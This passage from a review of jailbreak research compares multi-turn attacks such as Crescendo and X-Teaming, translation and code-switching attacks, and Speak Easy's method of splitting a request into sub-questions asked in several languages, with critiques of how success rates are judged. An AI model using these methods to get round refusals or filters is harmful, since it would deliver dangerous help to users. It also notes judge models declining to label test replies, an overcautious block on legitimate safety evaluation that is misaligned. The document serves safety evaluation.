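### Five attacks under equal conditions

Published success rates thus depend on the attack, on the search budget (how many turns, retries and restarts the attacker gets) and on how lenient the judge is. Zhang and colleagues built the MT-JailBench benchmark, released in May 2026, to separate these factors. They compared Crescendo with four other multi-turn attacks:

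- Chain of Attack plans a series of messages that should bring the replies closer and closer in meaning to the harmful request.
- FITD, short for "foot-in-the-door", starts from a harmless request and inserts intermediate ones on the way to the harmful one.
- ActorBreaker approaches the subject through people or things connected with it, and switches to another if the conversation fails.
- X-Teaming uses several language models to draw up different plans, carry them out and improve them.

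In all five, language models wrote the attacker's messages, so no human user took part. The targets were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models, and the requests were 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench.

Zhang and colleagues first ran each attack with the settings from its original paper and up to 50 interactions, each consisting of one message and its reply. They then limited every attack to three retries per turn and ten interactions, with no restarts after a failure. They also varied the judging. Each attack normally uses its own judge, but in the strict condition an attempt counted as a success only if it passed all three judges. Two of these, from Chain of Attack and FITD, give a yes-or-no verdict, and the third scores harm on a five-point scale. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

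| Target and attack | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o: Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4o: ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o: FITD | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4o: X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |
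| GPT-5: Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5: Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5: ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5: FITD | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5: X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |

The two controls reverse much of the original ranking. On GPT-4o, Crescendo moves from fourth place to first. FITD falls from 86.8% to 17.6%, entirely because all three judges have to agree; the smaller budget does not lower its score any further. The yes-or-no judge from Chain of Attack accepted fewer than half as many FITD successes as FITD's own judge did, which suggests that a judge designed for one attack can overstate that attack's success. ActorBreaker depends far more on its budget, and it loses over half its successes on GPT-4o when it cannot switch to a new subject.

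Chain of Attack had an 81.1% success rate against GPT-5 by its own measure, but under both controls it succeeded on only about one request in nine. No attack on GPT-5 had a success rate above 25.2% under those controls.

The strict condition may be a little unfair to the attacks with lenient judges. An attack that stops as soon as its own judge reports success may stop too early to meet the other two judges' criteria, even if it could have gone further. With 159 requests, a rate of 67% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so Crescendo's lead over X-Teaming on GPT-4o could be due to chance. Crescendo's slight improvement under the smaller budget is probably noise.

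Zhang and colleagues also swapped parts between the attacks. Crescendo succeeded much less often when they replaced its method of writing messages with another attack's. Changing the rules for retrying and restarting had more moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under both controls, write each message after reading the latest reply. The other three plan their messages in advance and revise them only after a failure. This is some evidence that a conversation gives an attacker useful information as well as more attempts.

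In a further test, X-Teaming's method used a new plan for every run, while Crescendo's reused one general plan and relied on chance variation in the wording. Crescendo's method reached high success rates within a few runs, and X-Teaming's took longer to reach about the same level, so a persistent attacker can evidently succeed by repeating one plan and doesn't need many clever strategies.

### Results on 21 models

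Zhang and colleagues combined the best parts into an attack called CrescendoX, which writes messages as Crescendo does and uses X-Teaming's rules for revising and retrying. They tested it on 21 models with a controlled budget. It beat both Crescendo and X-Teaming on 19 of them, with a median success rate of 78.6%. The table shows some of the results in per cent.

| Model | CrescendoX | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
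|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 99.4 | 87.4 | 96.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.9 | 64.8 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.2 | 73.0 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 84.3 | 78.6 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.4 | 64.8 | 73.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81.1 | 49.7 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5 | 62.9 | 40.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 52.2 | 36.5 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5 | 38.7 | 25.2 | 32.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.5 | 30.8 | 3.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 0.6 |

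Only the five-point judge scored this test, so the figures are probably somewhat higher than they would be with all three judges. On GPT-4o, plain Crescendo scores 78.6% with this judge alone and 67.3% with all three. The differences between models are much larger than that gap. Companies' choices evidently matter more than a model's age, since Llama 4 Scout did no better than the older Llama 3 70B (88.7%), while the rate for OpenAI's models fell by more than half between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues caution that the results for commercial models may reflect filters and monitoring around the model as well as the model itself. The models tested also predate others such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

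### One message instead of a conversation

MT-JailBench compares multi-turn attacks only with one another, so it does not show whether single messages would work as well. Song and colleagues tried to find out by comparing their MultiBreak conversations with single messages that a different program, ADV-LLM, generated for the same harmful aims. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In categories where single messages rarely worked, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8%.

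However, the comparison favours the conversations because of how Song and colleagues selected them. They generated candidates, tested them on several models, and kept those that succeeded often enough, using the same two judges that they later used for the main evaluation. The single messages came from another source. When two new judges scored the collection, its advantage over older sets of conversations shrank, and on Llama 3.1 8B an older set did better. The judges disagreed widely. For one small DeepSeek model, Meta's Llama Guard counted 83.3% of the conversations as successful in one try, while the GPT judge counted 26.6%. People's verdicts were closer to Llama Guard's, but Llama Guard also flagged 60% of the replies that people considered harmless.

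A more direct test is to send the same words in a single turn. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 537 successful jailbreak conversations by professional red-teamers, who are paid to find a model's weaknesses. They dropped the model's replies and combined the user's messages into one message, formatted as a bulleted list, a numbered list or a list inside program code. StrongREJECT scored the new replies, and a score of at least 0.25 counted as a success. Success rates are in per cent.

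| Model | Conversation | Bullets | Numbers | Code | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 81.4 | 68.2 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5 | 83.2 | 87.3 | 88.6 | 95.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0 | 63.1 | 62.6 | 59.2 | 70.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 95.9 |

Ha and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the single message beats the conversation on every model. But that column compares the best of three single-message attempts with one attempt at the conversation. For the individual formats, six of the twelve rates are above the original and six are below. The share of replies with the highest possible harm score fell in ten of the twelve cases, and for GPT-4o mini it dropped from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%. The judge also read only the last reply of each conversation, whereas the reply to a combined message answers all the questions at once.

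Even with these reservations, the combined messages worked strikingly often. The model had not agreed to anything earlier and had no replies of its own to continue, so for many of these requests the user's questions must have been enough. Some methods, such as telling the model to continue from its own refusal, did need the conversation and were less effective in a single message.

Bullwinkel and colleagues got a similar result when they put each of their five Crescendo conversations, including the model's answers, into one long user message. The share of the final reply that the classifier labelled harmful stayed almost exactly the same, and the attack generally still worked. When they instead hid the earlier answers from the model, the harmful share rose in some conversations and hardly changed in others. The model apparently responds to the content of its context, and it makes little difference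 whether the user or the model wrote it.

Taking turns with the model therefore seems to matter less than the text the exchange produces, but an attacker still has to get that text. Ha and colleagues started from conversations in which experts had already found, reply by reply, which questions worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that their one-message version isn't a practical attack, because the attacker would have to write the model's answers. Someone who knows little about the subject can't do that. For such a user, a conversation is the easiest way to find a wording that works and get the background information from the model.

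### Drift without an attacker

A long conversation may also change a model's answers when nobody is trying to change them. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task that filled the conversation with text, and then asked the question again. In their best-known result, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions. But a second model argued for the opposite view in those debates, so this result shows the effect of deliberate persuasion.

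Two of the tasks had no persuader. In one, the model read up to 80,000 words of political or historical writing before answering 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed its stated position in 27.2% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 18.4% and GPT-5 in 13.5%, generally in the political direction of the text. In the other task, the model searched for material itself and mostly took in short excerpts and summaries. The shifts were smaller, at 10.8% for Grok 4 and 1.7% for GPT-5.

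The shift generally grew as the model read more of the conservative texts, but with progressive texts it appeared early or not at all. Geng and colleagues also hid the sentences most closely related to each survey question from Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. This had no consistent effect, so the general slant of a text may influence a model more than any particular argument in it. In gradual steering, the accumulated tone of a conversation could similarly matter more than any one message.

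That remains a guess, because opinions on gun control are very different from refusals. The study included safety questions only in the tasks with a persuader, where the researchers chose questions that one model would answer and the other would refuse. A model could therefore be persuaded either to answer or to refuse, and Claude's refusals sometimes persuaded the other model that a question was harmful. The study did not test whether a long, innocent conversation makes a model more willing to answer a harmful request at the end.

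## Asking in other languages

After a refusal, a user can also switch languages. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse help with baking bread. The user might translate the whole question into Swahili, ask one question in English and the next in Swahili, or write an English sentence with only the word "bake" in Swahili. Most experiments test fully translated messages, so their results may not apply to conversations or sentences that mix languages.

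### Why a refusal may not carry over

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) uses the term "mismatched generalisation" for the gap between a model's broad command of languages and its mostly English safety training. Research on the safety of language models is also still centred on English, according to a 2025 survey by Yong, Ermis and colleagues, cited in *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026). The survey calls for researchers to document which languages they study and to measure safety across languages. A developer who tests refusals mainly in English will fix the failures found there but miss the same failures in Somali. Dahir points out that the bias also complicates measurement. Models may have met the well-known English test prompts during training but almost certainly not their Somali translations, so familiarity with the test could explain part of any difference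 between the English and Somali results.

One comparison suggests that a model gives fewer unsafe replies in languages it has been trained in. Deng and colleagues tested SeaLLM-v2, an open model whose developers had trained it further in Southeast Asian languages. It gave unsafe replies to 2.86% of harmful prompts in Vietnamese, 4.44% in Thai and 6.03% in Javanese, all covered by that training. In Bengali and Swahili, which the training did not cover, the rates were 26.03% and 30.48%. The extra training also improved the model's command of the three covered languages, so the comparison can't separate the effect of safety data from the effect of better understanding.

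A model may also fail to recognise the harm in a request. One possible reason is that models split words of less familiar languages into more tokens. In the four models that Dahir tested, an English word took about 1.09 tokens on average and a Somali word between 2.20 and 2.51. The model with the fewest tokens per Somali word also refused the most Somali requests. But the model with the second fewest refused the least, so token splitting is at best part of the explanation.

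Filters can have the same weakness. A filter trained mostly on English examples may pass a harmful message in Hausa that it would have stopped in English.

### Where refusal fails inside the model

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in English depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal representations. Removing this direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 languages and found that the direction taken from English worked almost as well in the others. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, summarise both findings and ask why translated requests still get through if languages share a refusal mechanism.

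They calculate the refusal direction from English prompts as

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\bar{h}_R - \bar{h}_C}{\lVert \bar{h}_R - \bar{h}_C \rVert}$$

where h̄_R is the average representation of the prompts the model refused and h̄_C the average of those it answered. The product r̂ · h(x) then measures how far a new prompt x lies along this direction, and Ifebi and colleagues treat refusal as a threshold: the model refuses if the product exceeds a value τ. As an illustration, let τ be 2. The English question about bread might score 3 and draw a refusal, while its Swahili translation scores 1.5 and draws a recipe. The refusal mechanism is intact in both cases, but the Swahili question doesn't set it off.

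To test whether the models had recognised the harm at all, the researchers paired each of 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench with a harmless prompt of similar length and structure, and translated both into 17 other languages. They then trained small classifiers to tell harmful from harmless prompts using only the models' internal representations. They scored the classifiers by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In three open-weight models of seven or eight billion parameters, the AUC was at least 0.85 in the better-resourced languages and in a middle group that includes Turkish, Hindi and Swahili. In Yoruba and Zulu, it fell close to chance in the models' later layers.

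Ifebi and colleagues conclude that refusal fails for two reasons. In the middle group of languages, the model's representation still contains the information that a request is harmful, but this contributes too little to the refusal score. In the languages with the least training text, that information is largely absent. They found no case in which a strong signal of harm reached the refusal mechanism and was then suppressed. If this is right, developers need to improve the signal that reaches the existing refusal mechanism rather than build a new mechanism for each language.

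The evidence for this account is suggestive. The harmless twins differ from the harmful prompts only in the harmful words, so a classifier could score well by learning those words. Ifebi and colleagues also report that the directions that mark harm in the lowest-resource languages are 85 to 90 degrees from the English ones. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so a noisy classifier could produce the same angle. A stronger test would be to amplify the harm signal inside the model and check whether the refusals return.

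### The first results, from 2023

Deng and colleagues first used Google Translate to translate 15 harmful prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 into 30 languages. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, gave unsafe replies to about 11% of the prompts in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones. For MultiJail, they added 300 prompts from Anthropic's records of attempts to attack its own models. The rates on this larger set were much lower. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies to translated prompts with no jailbreak text added.

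| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.63 | 4.34 | 11.32 | 14.92 |
| GPT-4 | 0.95 | 3.60 | 4.13 | 10.16 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that unsafe replies were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. For ChatGPT, this result depends heavily on Bengali, where 28.25% of replies were unsafe. The rates for the other two low-resource languages, Swahili (7.94%) and Javanese (8.57%), were below the medium-resource average and well below the rate for Thai (18.10%). The pattern is firmer for GPT-4, where the rates for all three low-resource languages were above the medium-resource average.

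The same study reports a much higher rate for Swahili (Kiswahili), with GPT-3.5 giving harmful replies 83.49% of the time. That rate comes from the "intentional" setting, which added jailbreak text to the prompts. The added text raised even the English rate to 72.06%, so it accounts for most of the effect. Marx and Dunaiski, who found translation alone mostly ineffective on recent commercial models, cite the 83.49% as if translation alone had produced it. The comparable 2023 figure, without the jailbreak text, is 7.94%, and measured against that, the improvement since then looks much smaller.

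Yong and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4 on 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench in twelve languages. They used Google Translate to translate the instructions and to turn the replies back into English. People then sorted the replies by whether they engaged with the request, refused it, or were unclear. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Language | Engaged | Refused | Unclear |
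|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 99.04 | 0.00 |
| Bengali | 13.27 | 80.77 | 5.96 |
| Zulu | 53.08 | 17.12 | 29.80 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08 | 45.19 | 11.73 |
| Hmong | 28.85 | 4.62 | 66.53 |
| Guarani | 15.96 | 18.27 | 65.77 |

The paper's 79% success rate counts a request as successful if any of the last four languages worked, so the attacker gets four tries. Yong and colleagues call this rate comparable to the best jailbreaks of the time, but the strongest jailbreak text in their comparison reached 55.77% in a single try. Zulu alone came close to that, even though the method needs only a free translation website.

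The two studies found nearly the same rate for GPT-4 in Bengali, which both tested, at 12.70% for Deng and colleagues and 13.27% for Yong and colleagues. The studies' headline rates, about 10% and 79%, differ mainly because they used different languages and Yong and colleagues allowed four tries. Deng and colleagues used three languages with tens of millions of speakers or more, while Yong and colleagues used lower-resource languages and classed Bengali as medium-resource.

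### When a reply is neither a refusal nor help

About two thirds of GPT-4's replies in Hmong and Guarani were unclear. Yong and colleagues report that the model often just named the language or translated the prompt into English. Sometimes it misread the request, for example by taking "script" to mean the script of a play instead of a computer script.

Such replies can distort a success rate in either direction. A model that barely understands the language looks safe if researchers count only harmful replies, but dangerous if they count every reply that isn't a refusal. Deng and colleagues met this problem with Llama 2. Its unsafe rate in low-resource languages was only 1.69%, about a ninth of ChatGPT's, but another 33.12% of its replies were irrelevant or didn't form natural sentences. In Thai, the share of such replies was 44.44%.

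Dahir measured this effect in Somali, a language with 15 to 20 million native speakers. He gave four small open-weight models 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench, once in English and once in Somali. He used a short English system prompt instructing the models to be helpful, harmless and honest. The numbers are replies out of 100.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
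|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |

Llama's refusals almost disappeared in Somali, but it complied with only 12 requests. Aya complied less often in Somali than in English, where it complied with 17. Dahir read all 30 Somali replies that counted as compliance and found nine coherent passages, all from Gemma. The rest were short assertions, broken Somali, or technical text with a lot of code. Some of the code might still have been usable, since a program runs the same way whatever language the surrounding text is in.

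He also asked the models 50 harmless questions in Somali. Gemma gave a helpful answer to 32% of them, Llama and Aya to 2%, and Qwen to none. A model that can't answer an ordinary question in Somali is unlikely to give good instructions for a crime. Aya refused 34% of the harmless questions but only 5% of the harmful ones, which suggests that its refusals in Somali had little to do with whether a question was harmful.

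Excluding the unclear replies makes two of the models look much safer. Gemma refused in 60 of its 70 interpretable Somali replies and Qwen in 25 of 29, or about 86% each. Llama refused in only 7 of 19, so poor Somali may not fully explain its low refusal rate, although the sample is small. Three of the four models also ran in compressed form, which may have damaged their Somali more than their English.

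The same caution applies to the success rates in *Minionese*, because Ifebi and colleagues count any reply that their judge doesn't classify as a refusal as a success. With plain translation, the success rate against Llama 3.1 8B averaged about 8% in the highest-resource languages and over 70% in the two lower groups, reaching 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. They removed incoherent replies first, but checked only the language, the validity of the characters and a minimum length of 20 characters, so a fluent reply on the wrong subject would pass. Since Dahir found 81 unclear replies in 100 from a compressed copy of the same model, the 100% rate in Yoruba probably means that the model stopped refusing, not that it helped every time.

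### Commercial and open-weight models in 2026

Larger commercial models are much better at languages such as Hausa and Zulu, so they are less likely to fail at a harmful request because of poor language skills. They also refuse more reliably. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of model in ten African languages. Grok 3 wrote scenarios set in particular countries and, for each scenario, two harmful and two harmless prompts in English. Google Translate produced the African-language versions, which native speakers then reviewed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored each reply from 0 to 100 on how well it handled the risk in the request and on how good its language was.

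| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (commercial) | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (commercial) | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Tiny Aya Global (open) | 49.0 | 79.6 | 35.2 | 74.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (open) | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
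| Qwen3.5 4B (open) | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

Outside English, the two commercial models lost 2.1 and 5.1 points of safety, while the open-weight models lost between 19 and 44. Size may matter more than openness, because the largest open-weight model tested had 31 billion parameters. The results are therefore weak evidence about the biggest open-weight systems. The judge belongs to the same model family as the top scorer and may favour its style, but that could hardly explain the whole difference between scores of 96.7 and 32.2.

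A model can get a low safety score without giving harmful help. Azime and colleagues found many cases of "incidental non-assistance", where a model failed to help with a harmful request only because its reply was garbled, incomplete or beside the point. They warn that a test of refusal alone could count these failures as safety. This protection would disappear once the developer improved the model's command of the language, unless the model also got better at recognizing harm.

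Each prompt was also a direct request in a single language. A small gap between Zulu and English in this test means GPT-5.6 Luna handled plain Zulu requests well, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to a Zulu speaker who kept asking.

### Filters in other languages

Azime and colleagues also tested whether filters, known as guard models, could tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. They report F1, a score that is high only if a filter catches most harmful prompts and raises few false alarms. Nearly half of the filters scored 53.1% or less in the African languages. Llama Guard and WildGuard, two widely used filters, tended to miss harmful prompts, while others more often flagged harmless ones. For someone who writes in Yoruba, the filter may therefore be too lax or may block ordinary questions, depending on which one the company chose.

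Filters can also perform poorly in better-resourced languages. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven filters in 13 language settings, including Arabic, German, Japanese and English. They wrote the test prompts directly in each language, based on rules in regional AI laws and policies. On the plainest prompts, Llama Guard 3 8B caught 34% of the violations and Qwen3Guard 8B caught 44%. When the same intentions were phrased as professional or official enquiries, the two filters caught 3% and 4%.

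The published averages combine all 13 settings, so these failures can't be attributed to language alone. Many of the prompts also break rules that the filters' developers may never have meant to enforce. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which was given the relevant rule with each prompt, caught 94% of the plain violations and 72% of the disguised ones. Still, judging by the drop between the two kinds of prompt, a polite, bureaucratic tone hid the intent from most filters in languages with plenty of training text.

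### Mixing languages

Bilingual people often mix languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. A filter or model that has learned to recognise harm in each language separately may still miss it in a mixture. Marx and Dunaiski describe an early test in which Song, Huang and colleagues (2024) translated individual words of harmful prompts into randomly chosen languages. GPT-3.5 gave harmful replies to 67.23% of the prompts and GPT-4 to 40.34%. Few bilingual people would mix languages so randomly, and both models are now old.

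Yoo, Yang and Lee (2025) built CSRT (code-switching red-teaming), a set of mixed-language prompts for testing models. Zhao and colleagues ran their eleven filters on both CSRT and MultiJail, where each prompt is in one language. Nine of the eleven did worse on the mixed prompts. Qwen3Guard 8B's F1 fell from 0.77 on MultiJail to 0.56 on CSRT, and gpt-oss-safeguard's fell from 0.80 to 0.63, but PolyGuard, a filter built for 17 languages, rose slightly from 0.78 to 0.81. The two sets are separate, so differences between their requests may also explain part of the drop.

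Ifebi and colleagues tested models instead of filters, leaving most of each prompt in English and translating only the words that distinguished it from its harmless counterpart. With these words in Zulu, the success rate was 85% on Llama 3.1 8B and 62% on Aya Expanse 8B. In Yoruba, the rates were 82% and 62%. Success rates varied less between high- and low-resource languages than when the whole prompt was translated, so the method depended less on finding a language the model knew poorly.

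Ifebi and colleagues suggest that code-switching disturbs the way a model identifies the language of its input. They measured the models' internals mainly on plain translation, so this explanation remains largely untested. A simpler explanation is that the model can't process the foreign word. Given an English question about baking bread with the word "bake" in Zulu, such a model might explain how to store bread. The user would still have no recipe, but a judge that counts every non-refusal as a success would count this answer as one.

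The paper also tested prompts written in a different script, such as Hindi in Latin letters. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 99% of these prompts in Hindi and Korean, but refused far more often when the same languages were written in their usual scripts. For French and Yoruba, which already use the Latin alphabet, the failure rate was zero on some models. Some of the figures are inconsistent, however. For Qwen, the paper reports a rate of 0% in Yoruba, 38 points below English, and a rate in Russian 48 points below English, which would be negative. The difference between scripts is large enough to justify repeating the experiment, but the exact numbers are not safe to rely on.

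None of these experiments switches languages between turns. When a user asks about flour in English and then about oven temperatures in Swahili, the model reads both questions before answering the second. Having part of the evidence in its strongest language could help the model recognise the user's purpose. Switching could also help the user, if harmless English turns set the context and the decisive question comes in a language in which the model refuses less reliably. The 2023 studies let an attacker try several languages for the same request, and Deng and colleagues found that at least one of nine languages worked for 27.30% of requests on GPT-4. But each attempt was a new conversation, so this figure measures the benefit of more tries, not the effect of switching languages within a conversation.

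### Translation and native speakers

Researchers who test a dozen languages can rarely read them all, so they depend on translation to prepare the prompts and judge the replies. Machine translation seems good enough for preparing prompts in larger languages. When Deng and colleagues replaced their native speakers' translations with Google Translate's, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose from 10.19% to 11.15%. An attacker who speaks only English could therefore have used a translation program without getting fewer unsafe replies.

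It is harder to check whether the replies were judged correctly. Deng and colleagues translated the replies into English and had GPT-4 label them, after finding that its labels agreed closely with people's (kappa = 0.86). But those people had also read the English translations, so the agreement shows only that GPT-4 could judge English text, not that the translations were accurate. A translation program that aims for fluent English may turn a broken sentence into a sensible one, or lose a detail that makes the reply harmful.

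The judge model's safety training can also interfere with labelling. Dahir used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label replies in Somali directly, and it declined to label 34 of the 800. He labelled those himself, then checked a sample of 74 other replies and agreed with the model on all of them. The sample contained only six cases of compliance, and no second Somali speaker checked his labels or his translations of the prompts. Azime and colleagues also found that some candidate judges blocked the material they were supposed to assess, which was one reason they chose GPT-5.6 Sol.

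Using native speakers as judges still leaves some doubt. Zhao and colleagues had ten people label each item in a sample, matching the text to annotators' first or main language, and these labels agreed with those from a panel of five models 81.6% of the time. Whether to judge the original reply or a translation also depends on the attacker. An attacker whose own language is Zulu reads the reply as the model wrote it, and only a Zulu speaker can say how useful it is. If the attacker used a translation website to write in Zulu, he will read the reply through the same website, with any errors it adds, so the translation should be judged instead.

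## Turns and languages combined

The claim examined here comes from Speak Easy, an attack that splits a request into parts and asks each part in several languages. Chan and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 as a simulation of how people without technical knowledge might misuse a chat model. In two other studies, researchers held whole conversations in languages other than English. Models often gave harmful replies in all three studies, but the results differ on how much the extra languages helped.

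### How Speak Easy works

Suppose again that a developer has trained a model to refuse all help with opening a lemonade stand. Speak Easy first has the target model split the request into three simpler questions, using a fixed prompt with four harmless worked examples. The questions might cover a good recipe, the running costs, and the best places and times to sell. A translation program then produces each question in six languages, two high-resource (English and Chinese), two medium-resource (Ukrainian and Turkish), and two low-resource (Zulu and Thai). Chan and colleagues count Thai as low-resource, although Deng and colleagues had put it in the medium group.

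The model answers all 18 questions, and the program translates the replies back into English. For each question q_i, two selection models then rate the six replies r_{i,1} to r_{i,6}, and the attack keeps the one with the highest total:

$$r_i^* = \arg\max_{j}\,\big[\,g_A(q_i, r_{i,j}) + g_I(q_i, r_{i,j})\,\big]$$

Here g_A is the score for actionability and g_I the score for informativeness, both between 0 and 1. The final answer is the three chosen replies, one after another. The recipe might come from the English reply, the costs from the Ukrainian one and the places to sell from the Zulu one.

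The selection models stand in for a user who reads all the replies and keeps the most useful. Chan and colleagues tested the models on pairs of replies that people had rated. The models picked the right reply in 83.5% of pairs for actionability and 95.6% for informativeness. All the pairs came from variants of the same ten replies, so the models may be less accurate on more varied material.

Chan and colleagues do not say whether the three questions are asked in one conversation or in separate ones. Their conference summary refers to "natural, multi-step conversations", but the paper's formulas include no conversation history. If each question starts a new conversation, earlier answers cannot make the model more or less likely to refuse, and Speak Easy tests only decomposition. "Multi-step" is therefore a safer description than "multi-turn".

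### Results on three models

Chan and colleagues ran the attack on GPT-4o and two open-weight models, Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used HarmBench and AdvBench, along with SORRY-Bench, a general collection of harmful instructions, and MedSafetyBench, a medical one. GPT-4o judged whether each attack had succeeded. Each cell in the table gives two success rates in per cent, the first for the direct request and the second for Speak Easy.

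| Test set | GPT-4o | Qwen2 72B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (200 requests) | 12.5 → 56.0 | 0.5 → 42.6 | 9.0 → 36.5 |
| AdvBench (520) | 1.0 → 68.2 | 0.6 → 35.6 | 3.1 → 46.5 |
| SORRY-Bench (450) | 15.8 → 60.4 | 13.8 → 39.3 | 26.0 → 41.3 |
| MedSafetyBench (450) | 7.3 → 37.3 | 5.8 → 24.9 | 16.4 → 20.4 |
| Average success rate | 9.2 → 55.5 | 5.2 → 35.6 | 13.6 → 36.2 |
| Average HarmScore | 0.180 → 0.759 | 0.129 → 0.664 | 0.278 → 0.605 |

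The success rate rose for every model on every test set. GPT-4o, the only commercial model of the three, had the largest average increase, although it was not the most compliant with direct requests. The abstract of Chan and colleagues' paper gives an average gain of 31.9 percentage points, but that figure also includes combinations of Speak Easy with two technical attacks.

The two measures disagree most on medical requests. For Llama 3.3, Speak Easy raised the judge's success rate on these requests by only four percentage points, but raised the mean HarmScore from 0.416 to 0.751. HarmScore favours this attack and is unreliable on medical requests, so the judge's success rate is probably the more cautious measure.

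Speak Easy's answers could also be up to three times as long as the replies to direct requests, because Chan and colleagues limited each reply to 256 tokens and Speak Easy joined three replies together. Some of the increase in success rate may come from this extra length, but length alone could hardly explain a rise from 1% to 68% on AdvBench.

### Splitting did most of the work

To find out which part of the attack mattered, Chan and colleagues varied the number of questions and languages on GPT-4o with the 200 HarmBench requests. Together with the result for direct requests, their figures fill a two-by-two table of success rates:

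| | English only | Six languages, best reply kept |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| Three questions | 43.0% | 56.0% |

Translation alone succeeded on 23 requests, compared with 25 for direct requests in English. Splitting the English requests across turns raised the number from 25 to 86, and adding the other five languages raised it to 112. Splitting alone therefore accounts for about 70% of the total increase.

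Asking one question in six languages gave the attack six replies to choose from. If each language had offered an independent 12.5% chance of success, at least one reply would have worked for about 55% of the requests. Instead, GPT-4o seems to have refused largely the same requests in every language. Chan and colleagues counted refusals for 81% of requests in this condition. When they split the requests into three questions, only 1.5% of the final answers contained a refusal.

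The languages have a larger effect when measured by HarmScore. The mean score was 0.099 for the direct request, 0.154 with six languages alone, 0.489 with three English questions and 0.779 with both. Adding the languages to the three questions accounted for 0.290 of the total increase of 0.680, though part of that 0.290 may come from HarmScore's bias towards the attack.

Asking five questions instead of three raised the success rate further, to 69.0%, but lowered the mean HarmScore to 0.732. Chan and colleagues suggest that the extra questions brought in irrelevant material. Refusals may also have lowered the score, because each question gives the model another chance to refuse. The share of final answers without a refusal fell from 98.5% to 89.0%, and a single refusal phrase sets the whole answer's HarmScore to zero.

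With three questions, the success rate rose from 43.0% in one language to 47.0% in three, 56.0% in six and 59.5% in nine. All of these comparisons come from one model and one set of 200 requests, so small differences, such as the one between six and nine languages, could be due to chance.

### Six languages are also six tries

Each question got one reply in the English-only attack but six in the six-language attack, where only the best reply counted. This practice, called best-of-n, raises success rates even if the model's safeguards are no weaker in other languages than in English. A fair test would ask each question six times in English and count the best reply, but Chan and colleagues don't report one.

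They also set the models to always choose the most probable next word, a setting called greedy decoding. Under this setting, repeating an English question would have produced nearly the same reply. A fair test would need either six wordings of each question or the randomness that chat products normally use.

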